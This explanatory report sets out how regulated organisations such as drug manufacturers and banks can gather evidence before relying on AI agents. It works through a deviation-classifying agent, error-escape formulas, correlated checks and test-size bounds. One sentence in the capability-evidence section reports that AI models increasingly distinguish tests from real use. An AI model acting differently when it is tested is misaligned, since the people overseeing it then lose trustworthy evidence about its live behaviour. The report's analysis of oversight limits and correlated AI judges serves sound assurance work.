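# Evidence standards for relying on AI agents in regulated organisations

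## What it means to rely on an AI agent in a regulated organisation

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as databases and email, without a person directing each step. Most current agents run on a large language model, which reads the material, picks the next step and writes the output. Drug manufacturers, banks and audit firms now use agents for work that a regulator may later inspect. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes several cases. The drug maker MSD uses agents on clinical documentation and quality review. A private bank owned by OCBC, a Singapore banking group, uses an agentic system to draft memos on where a customer's wealth came from.

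An organisation that wants to rely on an AI agent has to find out whether the agent can do the task and how much of its work the organisation can accept without checking. Testing the agent on old cases largely answers the first question, but mostly doesn't answer the second.

### Agents and bounded tasks

The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the disagreement to the computer science of the 1970s and show that even the leading developers stress different things. OpenAI emphasises how independently a system finishes a task for its user, while Anthropic emphasises the model's control over its own process and tools. Both definitions more or less share the feature that matters to a regulated organisation, which is that nobody prescribes each step the system takes. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK,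 uses the same criterion in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026).

IMDA separates two properties of an agent that are often conflated. An agent's action-space is the range of things it can do with the tools and permissions it has. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach its goal. An agent that can read files but not change them has a small action-space, even if it plans freely. The organisation sets both the action-space and the autonomy.

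A bounded task has defined inputs, permitted actions and a checkable result. "Put this report into one of three classes, using these documents" is a bounded task, while "Improve quality at the plant" is not. A result is checkable if a competent person with the same documents could tell a right answer from a wrong one, even if checking takes an hour and leaves room for argument.

### What quality and compliance staff do

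A regulated organisation needs official permission to do business and has to let outsiders inspect its work. An inspector cannot watch every vial being filled or every payment going out, so the organisation writes down how it will work and keeps proof that it worked that way. The quality function in a factory and the compliance function in a bank are responsible for this. Their staff approve procedures before anyone uses them and investigate any departures from them. In a bank, they also monitor transactions for signs of crime or error. Both functions keep records from which an outsider can work out, years later, who did what and on what grounds.

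In a drug manufacturer, the quality unit has the authority to approve or reject procedures, records and products. This authority is deliberately split. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, note that the person who investigates a departure from procedure may not also approve the remedy. This requirement for a second person existed long before anyone proposed using software to do the first person's work.

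An organisation remains legally responsible for work it hands to software. IMDA holds that organisations deploying agents, and the people overseeing them, remain accountable for what the agents do. *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (Hinks, 2026) reports that the FRC gave audit firms the same message. The detailed rules differ by sector, but the same reasons apply across sectors. The organisation holds the licence, chose the task, set the agent's permissions and can switch the agent off. A regulator can fine a company or withdraw its licence, but cannot do either to software. If responsibility passed to the software, a company could also avoid its duties by automating them.

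An organisation that buys an agent from a vendor still has to answer for its own use of the agent. A contract can require the vendor to disclose how the agent handles data, or to meet a performance guarantee. IMDA recommends settling such points in writing, and reconsidering the deployment where gaps remain. But the patient who receives the medicine has no contract with the vendor. If something goes wrong, the manufacturer has to explain to an inspector why it accepted the agent's output, and good test results from the vendor are not a sufficient explanation.

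### An agent that reads deviation reports

The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Deviation management in NHS aseptic units*, written for British hospital units that prepare injectable medicines, defines a deviation as anything that happens in production that nobody planned or expected, including errors, departures from authorised procedures, equipment failures and test results outside their limits. The record of a deviation gives the facts, the time and place, the supporting evidence, an initial view of the impact and whatever staff did to make things safe.

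*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) contains an invented but typical case. At 03:14, the pressure in an isolator (a sealed enclosure that protects a sterile product) drops to 8.2 millibar, below the minimum of 10.0. It stays low for six minutes while the line is filling a batch. Staff investigate and attribute the drop to a brief disturbance in the ventilation. Eight hours after the alarm, the Qualified Person, whose signature releases a batch for use, signs the decision.

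Somebody also has to judge how serious such an event is. WHO's *Deviation Handling and Quality Risk Management* (2013), a non-binding note from the World Health Organization for vaccine makers, uses three classes:

- A **minor** deviation affects no quality attribute of the product, no critical process parameter and no equipment critical to the process or its control. One example is a faulty balance that staff use only to weigh raw materials on arrival.
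- A **major** deviation does affect one of these, but harm to patients is unlikely. An untrained person performing sterility tests would count.
- A **critical** deviation affects one of these and harm to patients, staff or the environment is highly probable, as when production uses an expired active ingredient.

The same kind of event can belong to different classes depending on where it happens. In WHO's examples, a pressure reading outside its limits is minor in a washing area and major in a sterile filling area. WHO adds that a manufacturer could class these examples differently with proper justification, so even experts will sometimes disagree about the right class.

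The class then determines how much work follows. For a minor deviation, staff correct the problem, confirm that the correction worked and log it, but they need not look for the root cause. A major or critical deviation requires a root-cause investigation, corrective action and, if a batch is involved, a decision about what to do with it.

A hypothetical drug manufacturer has a quality unit that handles 2,000 deviation reports a year, about 40 of them critical. It introduces an agent that reads each report, classifies it as minor, major or critical, and drafts the investigation. The design is close to one that Rombach and colleagues propose. In their version, ordinary workflow software gives the model the description of the deviation, relevant extracts from the company's procedures and the pattern of past classifications. The model returns a class, and the software checks that it is one of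 the three permitted words and that "critical" has triggered the required notice to the authorities. If either check fails, the software sends the task back to the model with a note of the fault.

This task is bounded, and the software enforces the bounds well, but it cannot check the model's judgement. Rombach and colleagues make clear that a classification can be perfect in form and factually wrong. If the model labels a critical deviation "minor", the label passes both checks because it is a permitted word with no notice attached.

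### Capability evidence and reliance evidence

Capability evidence shows that an agent can complete a task under test conditions. For example, the quality unit might run the agent on several hundred closed reports whose classification its experts agree on, and find that the agent matches the experts on 98% of them.

That figure can mislead even as a measure of capability. Only 2% of the reports are critical, so a program that never labelled a report critical would be right 98% of the time on whether a report is critical, yet miss every one that is. The quality unit can fix this by scoring the critical reports separately. Other gaps are harder to fix within a test.

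Closed reports are easier for an agent than live ones because somebody has already followed up the missing readings and tidied the description, and the file may contain findings that nobody had on the day the report came in. Next year's reports may concern a machine that the plant does not yet own. The agent may also behave differently in live use. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it has become more common for AI models to distinguish a test from real use.

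The test's larger limitation is that it ends when the agent answers. Reliance means letting an agent's output or action take effect with less independent checking than it would otherwise get. Whether that is safe depends on what happens after a wrong answer. Two factories might use the same agent, with the same 98% test score. In one, an experienced reviewer reads every report and has time to open the underlying records before the batch leaves the site. In the other, the reviewer has two minutes per report, and the batch has often already shipped. The second factory will send out more bad product, even though the capability evidence is identical.

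So the organisation also needs reliance evidence, which shows that the agent, the people working with it and the checks around it together keep harmful errors acceptably rare in actual use.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, come at the same problem from engineering. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, they argue, may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable on its own, because an assistant has a person behind it who can catch the failures. They want developers to report more than average success:

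- whether the agent does the same thing when someone runs it twice
- whether it copes with a reworded instruction or a broken tool
- whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong
- how bad its failures are

Measuring these four properties is an improvement on a single score. But they are all properties of the agent, and no measurement of the agent will show whether the reviewer on the night shift reads its drafts. Rabanser and colleagues present their measures as an addition to human oversight and monitoring.

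Better agents leave less for the checks to catch, and the FRC accepts that consistently good test results, with trained staff, may justify a lighter review. But even an agent good enough to leave nothing to catch would not make the distinction pointless, because somebody would have to establish that errors are that rare in live work, on the 40 reports a year where errors matter, and that is a question about actual use.

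*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) observes that a less capable agent can run by itself on simple, well-defined tasks, while a very capable one may have to consult its user before every action. An organisation can reasonably rely on an agent with a mediocre test score where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

### Four levels of reliance

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea vehicles remotely. Feng and colleagues use five levels for AI agents, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. They treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. For reliance, a simpler scale is enough, based on the independent check made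 on the agent's output before it takes effect.

**The agent drafts and a person redoes the work.** The person classifies the report from the original documents, preferably before seeing the agent's answer, and the person's classification is the one that counts. This saves no labour, but it gives the manufacturer a growing record of where the two disagree.

**The agent drafts and a person reviews.** The reviewer reads the report and the draft, corrects any errors and signs. OCBC's wealth memos are produced this way. This arrangement is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other information should make them doubt it. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of designing approvals. If a reviewer signs everything without checking, the organisation is in effect operating at the highest level of reliance, even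 though nobody decided that it should.

**The agent acts and a person reviews a sample.** The agent's classification takes effect immediately, and the reviewer later reads, say, one report in ten. A random tenth of 2,000 reports would contain about four of the 40 critical ones.

**The agent acts alone.** Logs still exist, and people may read them after something has gone wrong, but no routine check remains.

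Whoever proposes one of these levels has to answer five questions about it. Which cases does it cover? What errors would matter? Who would notice one, and how soon? Can anyone undo the effect? For the deviation agent the answers look roughly like this:

| Level | Which cases | What errors matter | Who would notice | How soon | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts; a person redoes the work | All 2,000, but the agent's class decides none | Errors that show the agent is unfit for a higher level | The person comparing the two answers | As soon as they compare | Nothing to undo |
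| Drafts; a person reviews | All 2,000, each with a human signature | Plausible errors that a reviewer would accept | The reviewer, given time and the source records | Before signing, or else much later | Easily before signing |
| Acts; a person reviews a sample | All 2,000, most without a human reader | Rare, serious errors that the sample is likely to miss | The reviewer, for sampled reports only | At the next round of sampling | While the batch is still on site |
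| Acts alone | All 2,000, including kinds of event that no test covered | Every harmful error | A laboratory, a customer, an inspector or a patient | Perhaps months later | Often only in part: a recall cannot retrieve doses already given |

A single error rate is not enough to assess the agent, because its two kinds of mistake have very different consequences. If the agent calls a minor deviation critical, investigators waste some days and a batch is delayed, but people notice the mistake because the investigation finds very little. Calling a critical deviation minor is more dangerous and less likely to be noticed, because staff make a correction, log it and move on, and nobody has a reason to open the file again.

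An organisation can rely on an agent to different degrees for different tasks. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, and a person audits a cross-section every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before anything happens, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%.

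The drug manufacturer might copy this and let the agent act on minor deviations while a person reviews the major and critical ones. But the agent assigns the class, so a critical deviation that it mislabelled as minor would get only the lightest check, and people would mainly read the reports that the agent had already classed as serious. A safer rule would depend on something the agent does not decide, such as where the deviation happened. For example, a person could review every report from the sterile filling area, whatever class the agent gives it.

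## How detection and correction change the evidence needed

Three quantities affect how many of the agent's wrong classifications take effect in a year. The error rate, *p*, is the share of reports the agent misclassifies. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of those errors that a check catches. The third, *c*, is the chance that somebody corrects a caught error before it does harm.

An error escapes if the check misses it, which happens to a share 1 − *d* of the errors. It also escapes if the check catches it but the correction comes too late, which happens to a share *d*(1 − *c*). These shares add up to 1 − *dc*, so as a share of all reports:

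escaped-error rate = *p*(1 − *dc*)

Suppose people review all 2,000 deviation reports. The agent misclassifies 5% of them, and reviewers catch 80% of its errors and correct 95% of those before they cause harm. The agent then makes 100 errors a year, of which reviewers catch 80 and correct 76 in time. The other 24 errors, or 1.2% of all reports, include 20 that reviewers miss and 4 that they catch but don't correct in time.

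The quality unit can also use the formula to calculate the highest agent error rate it can accept. If it will tolerate 10 escaped errors a year (0.5% of reports), an unchecked agent may err in at most 0.5% of reports. With the reviewers just described, the agent may err in about 2%. With checks that catch and correct 95% of errors, it may err in 10%. Better checks reduce what the manufacturer has to prove about the agent, but it must also show that the checks catch and correct as many errors as it assumed.

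Like an overall test score, an average detection rate can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 4 of the agent's 100 errors are critical deviations labelled minor. If reviewers caught only one of these four but 79 of the other 96 errors, their detection rate would still be 80%. The quality unit should therefore apply the formula separately to each kind of error, starting with critical deviations labelled minor.

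Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulates US food-assistance payments and models detection and correction separately. Caseworkers make the errors and an AI system looks for them. The simulation assumes that the system flags 80% of the errors visible in a case file, and that a reviewer who follows up a flag gets the error corrected 80% of the time. Staff would therefore correct only 64% of the visible errors, even if they followed up every flag.

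### A better agent can let more errors through

If the manufacturer switches to an agent that errs in 2% of reports and reviewers still catch 80% of its errors, about 10 errors escape each year. But reviewers who seldom find errors may check less carefully. If their detection rate falls to 30%, they catch 12 of the year's 40 errors and correct about 11 in time. About 29 escape, or 1.43% of reports, which is more than escaped with the previous agent. The switch reduces the number of escaped errors only if reviewers catch at least 42% of the new agent's errors.

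A diligent reviewer can reasonably check less as an agent improves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the time a missed error will take to fix later. In its example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix once found, and ten hours to fix if missed. On those figures, when the agent's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, the reviewer cuts checking from about nine minutes per draft to about four. Detection drops from 83% to 58%, and the share of drafts with a missed error stays at about 0.85%, so the better agent saves time but does not improve the finished work. Quality improves only once the agent errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts, when checking would take more time than it saves.

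That reviewer knows the agent's true error rate, 2%. One who believes it is 1.2% would check for less than two minutes and catch only 30% of the errors. The exact figures depend on Lijo's assumption about how long errors take to find, and a missed critical deviation should count as far more than ten hours lost. Whatever the search times, though, a reviewer who trusts the agent too much never checks for longer or misses fewer errors than one who knows the true rate.

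Lijo also tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief when it was told that the drafter made errors at a tenth of its true rate. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment used one model and no human reviewers, though people overseeing a coding agent in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were also often highly confident while missing hidden defects.

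Sending reviewers more work is not a dependable remedy, because their attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that when reviewers tire, the safest policy refers fewer than all actions to them. The quality unit cannot assume that a detection rate measured with one agent at one workload will hold for another agent or workload, so an upgrade that improves *p* is a reason to measure *d* again.

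### Correcting an error in time

Reviewers can notice an error without correcting it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system for rating teaching videos, which researchers tested by planting errors in its output. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors but revised only 21% of their own ratings on those items, compared with 17% where the AI was right.

The timing of reviews matters as much as the willingness to act on them. Suppose a batch leaves the site ten days after the agent classifies a deviation, and blocking a shipment takes two days. If reviewers check the agent's decisions every week, they can stop every batch whose error they catch. If they check every 30 days, they can stop a batch only when the next review falls within eight days of the error, so *c* is about 27%. With the original agent, about 79 of its 100 errors would then escape, even though the reviewers catch the same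 share of errors as before.

Some effects cannot be undone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the state of a system, which engineers can restore, from its outside consequences, which may remain. Changing "minor" to "critical" in the database takes seconds, but it does not bring back a vial or unsend an email to a supplier. If an agent only writes drafts, its reviewers can achieve a high *c* with almost no extra effort.

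Somebody also needs the authority to stop the agent. A reviewer on the night shift who sees three wrong classifications in a row should be able to suspend the agent without waiting for a committee. At 2,000 reports a year, the agent would process about 16 more during a three-day wait.

The formula counts errors one at a time, but software tends to repeat its mistakes. If the agent misreads the units on a new pressure sensor, the reviewer who catches this has probably found one of several wrong classifications. To find the others, the manufacturer needs a record of which version of the agent handled each report, with which instructions and documents. Old errors can also cause new ones, because the agent's input for each new report includes the pattern of past classifications.

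Much of the evidence for *c* is ordinary. The manufacturer can compare the dates on which each error happened, was found and stopped having an effect. It can also rehearse a suspension and time it.

### Why a second check adds less than it seems to

Adding a second check to a weak one usually helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests, because some errors are harder to spot than others and both checks tend to miss them. If each check misses 42.5% of errors, the two together would miss 42.5% of 42.5%, or about 18%, only if they failed independently.

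Suppose half of the agent's 100 errors are easy to spot and half are hard. A check catches 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, so on average it misses 42.5% of the errors.

| Errors still uncaught | Hard | Easy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| After one check | 40 | 2.5 | 42.5 |
| After a second check with the same strengths | 32 | 0.1 | 32.1 |
| After a second check with the opposite strengths | 2 | 2 | 4 |

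Two similar checks together miss 32% of the errors, compared with the 18% expected if the checks were independent. The first check removes nearly all the easy errors, so almost all those that reach the second are hard to catch. A third check of the same kind would still leave about 26% of the errors.

The theory behind this comes from software for aircraft and other critical systems, where engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program and combine the outputs by vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that such versions fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the chance that two versions both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. For the two similar checks, the square is 0.181 and the variance is 0.141, which add up to the 32%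 in the table.

The difference can be much larger when failures are rare. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but in the example both fail on 0.37%, more than a hundred times as many. They also review an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, each tested on a million cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three that decided by majority were still about ten times more reliable, on average, than single versions. So a second check is usually worth having, but nobody can calculate how much it adds without measuring how often both checks fail on the same case.

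The last row of the table shows how to do better. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to versions produced by different methods. The covariance between the two kinds of difficulty replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If one method does well where the other does badly, the pair can fail together less often than independence predicts.

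This can happen with real checks. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, used data from an experiment in which students looked for planted faults in simulated railway signalling programs. Some read the code and others tested how the program behaved. On one program, two rounds of reading would leave 25.3% of the faults and two rounds of testing would leave 32.9%. One round of each would leave 17.9%, less than the 21.7% expected if the two methods missed faults independently. On another program, one round of each would also leave fewer faults than two rounds of either method, but slightly more than expected under independence.

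The same reasoning applies to a person working with a machine. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, work through a hypothetical case in which software marks suspicious features on breast X-rays and a specialist decides. Cutting the software's failures tenfold on the easy cases, which make up 90% of cases, lowers the share of cancers missed only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because the specialist was already finding most of those. The same improvement on the difficult 10% lowers the share from 18.9% to 17.1%.

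A second AI model can check the first without getting tired, but it may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, and concluded that the ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, no number of such judges would give more information than about five independent ones. Using a different type of model may not solve the problem either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two types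 of AI judge tended to be wrong in the same places.

A second reader of the same draft is therefore less useful for the deviation reports than someone who reads the pressure log without seeing the draft.

### How engineering standards treat undetected errors

Long before AI agents existed, engineers were rating failures by how easily a check would catch them. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team draws a process as a flowchart and lists what could go wrong, with the causes and effects. As *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* describes, the team then scores each failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10. A high detectability score means the failure is hard to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

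In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, Wheeler (2011) argues that this multiplication is meaningless because the scores are only rankings. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The formula *p*(1 − *dc*) avoids this problem because it multiplies probabilities, and 40% is twice 20%. In Wheeler's example from the car industry's manual, a dangerous failure that occurs without warning scores 360, the same as a flaw in fit and finish. Both affect about one vehicle in three, but the design team has a fairly good chance of catching the dangerous failure and no chance of catching the cosmetic one, which exactly offsets the difference in danger.

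Wheeler would sort failures by severity first, then by probability, then by detectability. This stops a cosmetic flaw from outranking a dangerous one, but it also ranks a very rare, easily caught disaster above a serious failure that happens constantly and goes undetected. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, the car industry's newer handbook no longer multiplies the three scores, and teams instead look them up together in a table of priorities. For the deviation agent, either method would keep a critical deviation labelled minor from being hidden in an average.

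ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, takes a similar approach to the software tools that engineers use during development. Siemens, which sells such tools, describes two judgements. The first, tool impact, is whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. The second, tool error detection, is how confident the engineers are that they would prevent or catch the fault, classed as high, medium or anything lower. Together these determine a tool confidence level. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* explains that a tool at the first level needs no formal qualification, either because it cannot affect safety or because existing work is very likely to expose its errors. Tools at the second and third levels need formal qualification.

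The same tool may therefore need extensive evidence at one company and none at another. This is sensible, and it is close to how the US Food and Drug Administration uses "model influence", the weight of a model's output beside other evidence. The weakness is that the class for tool error detection depends on a judgement of confidence, so a company could convince itself that it merits the top class without ever planting an error to see whether anyone finds it.

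In aviation, a software tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. This rule comes from DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, and its companion DO-330 on software tools. The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) recognises both in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. According to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, qualification should give at least as much confidence as the process the tool replaces.

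Under that rule, an agent would need no qualification if a person verified its every classification, but it would need qualification if people only sampled its work. The Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS) confirms that, for all but the lowest of the five qualification levels, the rule also covers tools that engineers use to build or verify another tool, if nobody verifies their output. By the same logic, a manufacturer that replaced its human reviewer with a second AI model would need evidence about that model too. These rules predate AI agents, so a quality unit can borrow their logic more safely than their procedures. It also has to require more than a signature before it treats an output as verified.

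### Whether checking can replace proof of the agent's reliability

For some tasks, an organisation can rely on checking an agent's work without proving anything about the agent itself. If an agent gets 20% of reports wrong but checks catch and correct 99% of the errors, only four errors a year get through. Similarly, if an agent matches payments to invoices and ordinary software can confirm every match, the agent's error rate affects the cost of the work much more than its safety. Judging the seriousness of a deviation is different, because no program can confirm the answer.

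Often nobody has measured *d*, so it could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. With an agent that errs in 5% of reports and a *c* of 95%, between 5 and 100 errors could then escape each year. Review records do little to narrow this range. Suppose reviewers corrected the agent 12 times last year. They may have caught 80% of 15 errors, or 30% of 40. The log would look the same in both cases, but about 4 errors would have escaped in the first and 29 in the second. Counting the items that people approved doesn't help either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the large volume of AI-written code passing human review doesn't show how closely anyone looked or whether the review changed any decisions. To measure *d*, the manufacturer has to know about errors that the reviewers missed. It can plant errors in reports, or have an expert redo a random selection of reports from the original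 records.

Checking also fails when the agent and the reviewer lack the same information. In the benefits simulation, Chohlas-Wood assumes that AI review cannot flag income from a job the applicant never disclosed, because the file contains no sign of it. Similarly, if a deviation report leaves out an open door, the agent would call the event minor and a reviewer reading the same report would agree. For such errors *d* is close to zero however many people sign, so the manufacturer needs better reports or a check that draws on other information.

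When the effect is irreversible, a check that comes afterwards has a *c* of zero, so the escaped-error rate is *p*. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they run, partly because wrong actions can be costly or irreversible and reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch them. A check before the effect can still work, but it is slow, and it is the step organisations most want to drop. A detected failure is normally less serious than an undetected one, because control can pass to a higher authority. For critical functions, however, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) assumed that no authority could cope in time, so they counted detected and undetected failures alike. A quality unit is in the same position if it learns that an agent misclassified a deviation only after patients have received the doses. To let the agent act first in such cases,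 the unit needs evidence that the agent itself almost never makes that error.

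## How many correct results support a claim about error rates

Suppose the quality unit gives the agent 300 critical deviations and it classifies every one correctly. The agent may still miss some in future, because an agent that misses 1 in 500 would more often than not classify all 300 correctly. A perfect result can rule out only error rates that would have made that result very unlikely.

### What a clean record shows

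An agent that errs on a share *p* of cases gets one case right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual convention is to find the *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. Statisticians call it the 95% upper confidence bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for more than about 30 cases the bound is close to 3/*n*. By this "rule of three", 300 cases with no errors support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

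The 95% confidence level means that an agent with an error rate of 1% would pass a test of 300 cases only about one time in 20. It doesn't mean that this agent has a 95% chance of having an error rate below 1%, because that chance also depends on how likely such a low error rate was before the test.

If the agent makes a mistake, the same claim needs a larger test:

| Errors in the test | Cases needed for a 5% bound | For a 1% bound | For a 0.1% bound |
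|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 300 | 3,000 |
| One | 93 | 470 | 4,700 |
| Two | 124 | 630 | 6,300 |

An organisation that accepts a lower confidence level needs fewer cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies AI systems trained by trial and error, gives the number of cases needed to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5% as 45 with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

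The quality unit should set the number of cases and the number of permitted errors before it starts testing. Otherwise it could keep testing until it happened to get a good run.

A good agent can also fail the test. An agent that truly misses 0.5% of critical deviations meets a 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of classifying 300 in a row correctly. Such an agent is more likely to pass a larger test that allows a few errors, though the test needs a very large number of cases when the true rate is close to the limit. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) examined when one AI agent can skip another's message without changing its answer. In five set-ups the observed rate of changed answers was below the 5% limit, but proving to the study's strict standard that the true rate was also below it would have taken between 3,975 and 79,333 questions.

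### Finding 300 critical deviations

Only critical cases count towards a claim about missed critical deviations. A random sample of 300 reports would contain about six, and classifying all six correctly would rule out only miss rates above 39%. Correctly classifying all 40 critical reports from a full year would rule out miss rates above about 7%, but a 7% rate would still mean about three misses a year. At 40 a year, the plant would need seven and a half years to collect 300 critical reports.

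The quickest way to get enough cases is to use the archive. The manufacturer may already have 300 critical deviations on file, and the agent can probably read them all in an afternoon. The quality unit then has to assume that next year's deviations will resemble the old ones, and staff have to reconstruct each report as it stood on the first day. A less obvious problem is that the archive lists a deviation as critical only if somebody recognised it as critical. Critical deviations that people missed are filed as minor, and they may well be the hardest to recognise.

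Staff could instead write critical reports and plant them among the real ones. They then have to assume that invented deviations are as difficult to detect as real ones, or make the test harder. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) sets out when a bound from a harder test also holds for live work. Suppose the agent misses 0.5% of critical deviations with full descriptions and 3% of those with sketchy ones, and a fifth of live reports are sketchy. Its live miss rate is 1%. If half the planted reports are sketchy, its miss rate in the test is 1.75%, so an upper bound on the test miss rate is also an upper bound on the live one.

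This works only if the planted reports of each type resemble live reports of that type, and if staff know which type is harder. If they guessed wrong and made 95% of the planted reports full reports, the test miss rate would be about 0.6%, and the agent would look better than it is.

A company with eight similar plants could pool their reports and collect 300 critical ones in about a year. But the pooled miss rate is an average, so 1% across eight equal plants could mean 8% at one and none at the others. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that the reliability of the same software can vary considerably between users. The company can compare the plants before pooling, but with 40 critical cases from each it would notice only large differences.

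IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues think it reasonable to object that this is too strict, because experience from a slightly different setting is still relevant. Such experience should count for less, but it is hard to decide how much less.

### What breaks the calculation

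The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If 300 critical reports came from only 60 faults, with one unreliable door seal, for example, causing several reports, the agent may have solved 60 problems rather than 300. The bound would then be closer to 5% than to 1%. For this reason, *SpecLook* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions about pictures, bases its bound on the number of pictures rather than the number of questions.

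The steps within a single task are not independent cases either, because each step depends on what came before (*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, 2026). Running the agent five times on one report also does not give five independent cases, although *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes independent errors between runs when it calculates the benefit of letting them vote. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

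Each kind of report also has to appear in the test about as often as it does in live work, unless the unit deliberately makes the test harder. If staff choose well-written files because they are easier to score, the bound applies only to well-written files.

Wrong reference answers can make an agent look worse or better than it is. If experts wrongly marked 1% of the 300 test reports as critical, a perfect agent would appear to make three mistakes and would fail. If the experts and the agent overlook the same sign of contamination, the test will miss the error. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but that doubts about the testing equipment and the reference answers matter more in such tests. An agent might read 3,000 reports in a day, but an expert who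 spends half an hour on each would need 1,500 hours to determine the right answers.

Conditions can also change after the test. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail the next day. They argue that most software doesn't have a constant chance of failure, because the result can depend on stored data and on surroundings that keep changing. They conclude that many statistical models of software reliability don't deserve confidence.

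In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) reply that the leap-year example is a textbook sampling mistake, because the test should have covered all the dates on which the program would run. They add that more general models exist for cases where the chance of failure varies. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) also argues that the examples do not meet the conditions of the model they are meant to discredit.

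The replies are right about the mathematics, but Daniels and Tudor have a practical point. Nobody can sample next year's reports in advance, and the deviation agent depends on stored data because its input includes the pattern of past classifications. The quality unit should state which products, machines and report forms its test covered, and treat the bound as unproven for anything else.

### When the model changes

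A test result applies only to the version tested, so Daniels and Tudor hold that each new version requires repeating the whole exercise. This is hard on a company whose vendor updates the model several times a year, particularly if each version is better than the last.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how much of the old version's record carries over to the new one. If the old version is known to miss a share *p* of cases, and the assessor has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse, then the new version's worst-case expected miss rate before any testing is 1 − *c*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 1%, this rate is 1% if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, but 10.9% if the assessor is only 90% sure, because a version that is worse could miss every case.

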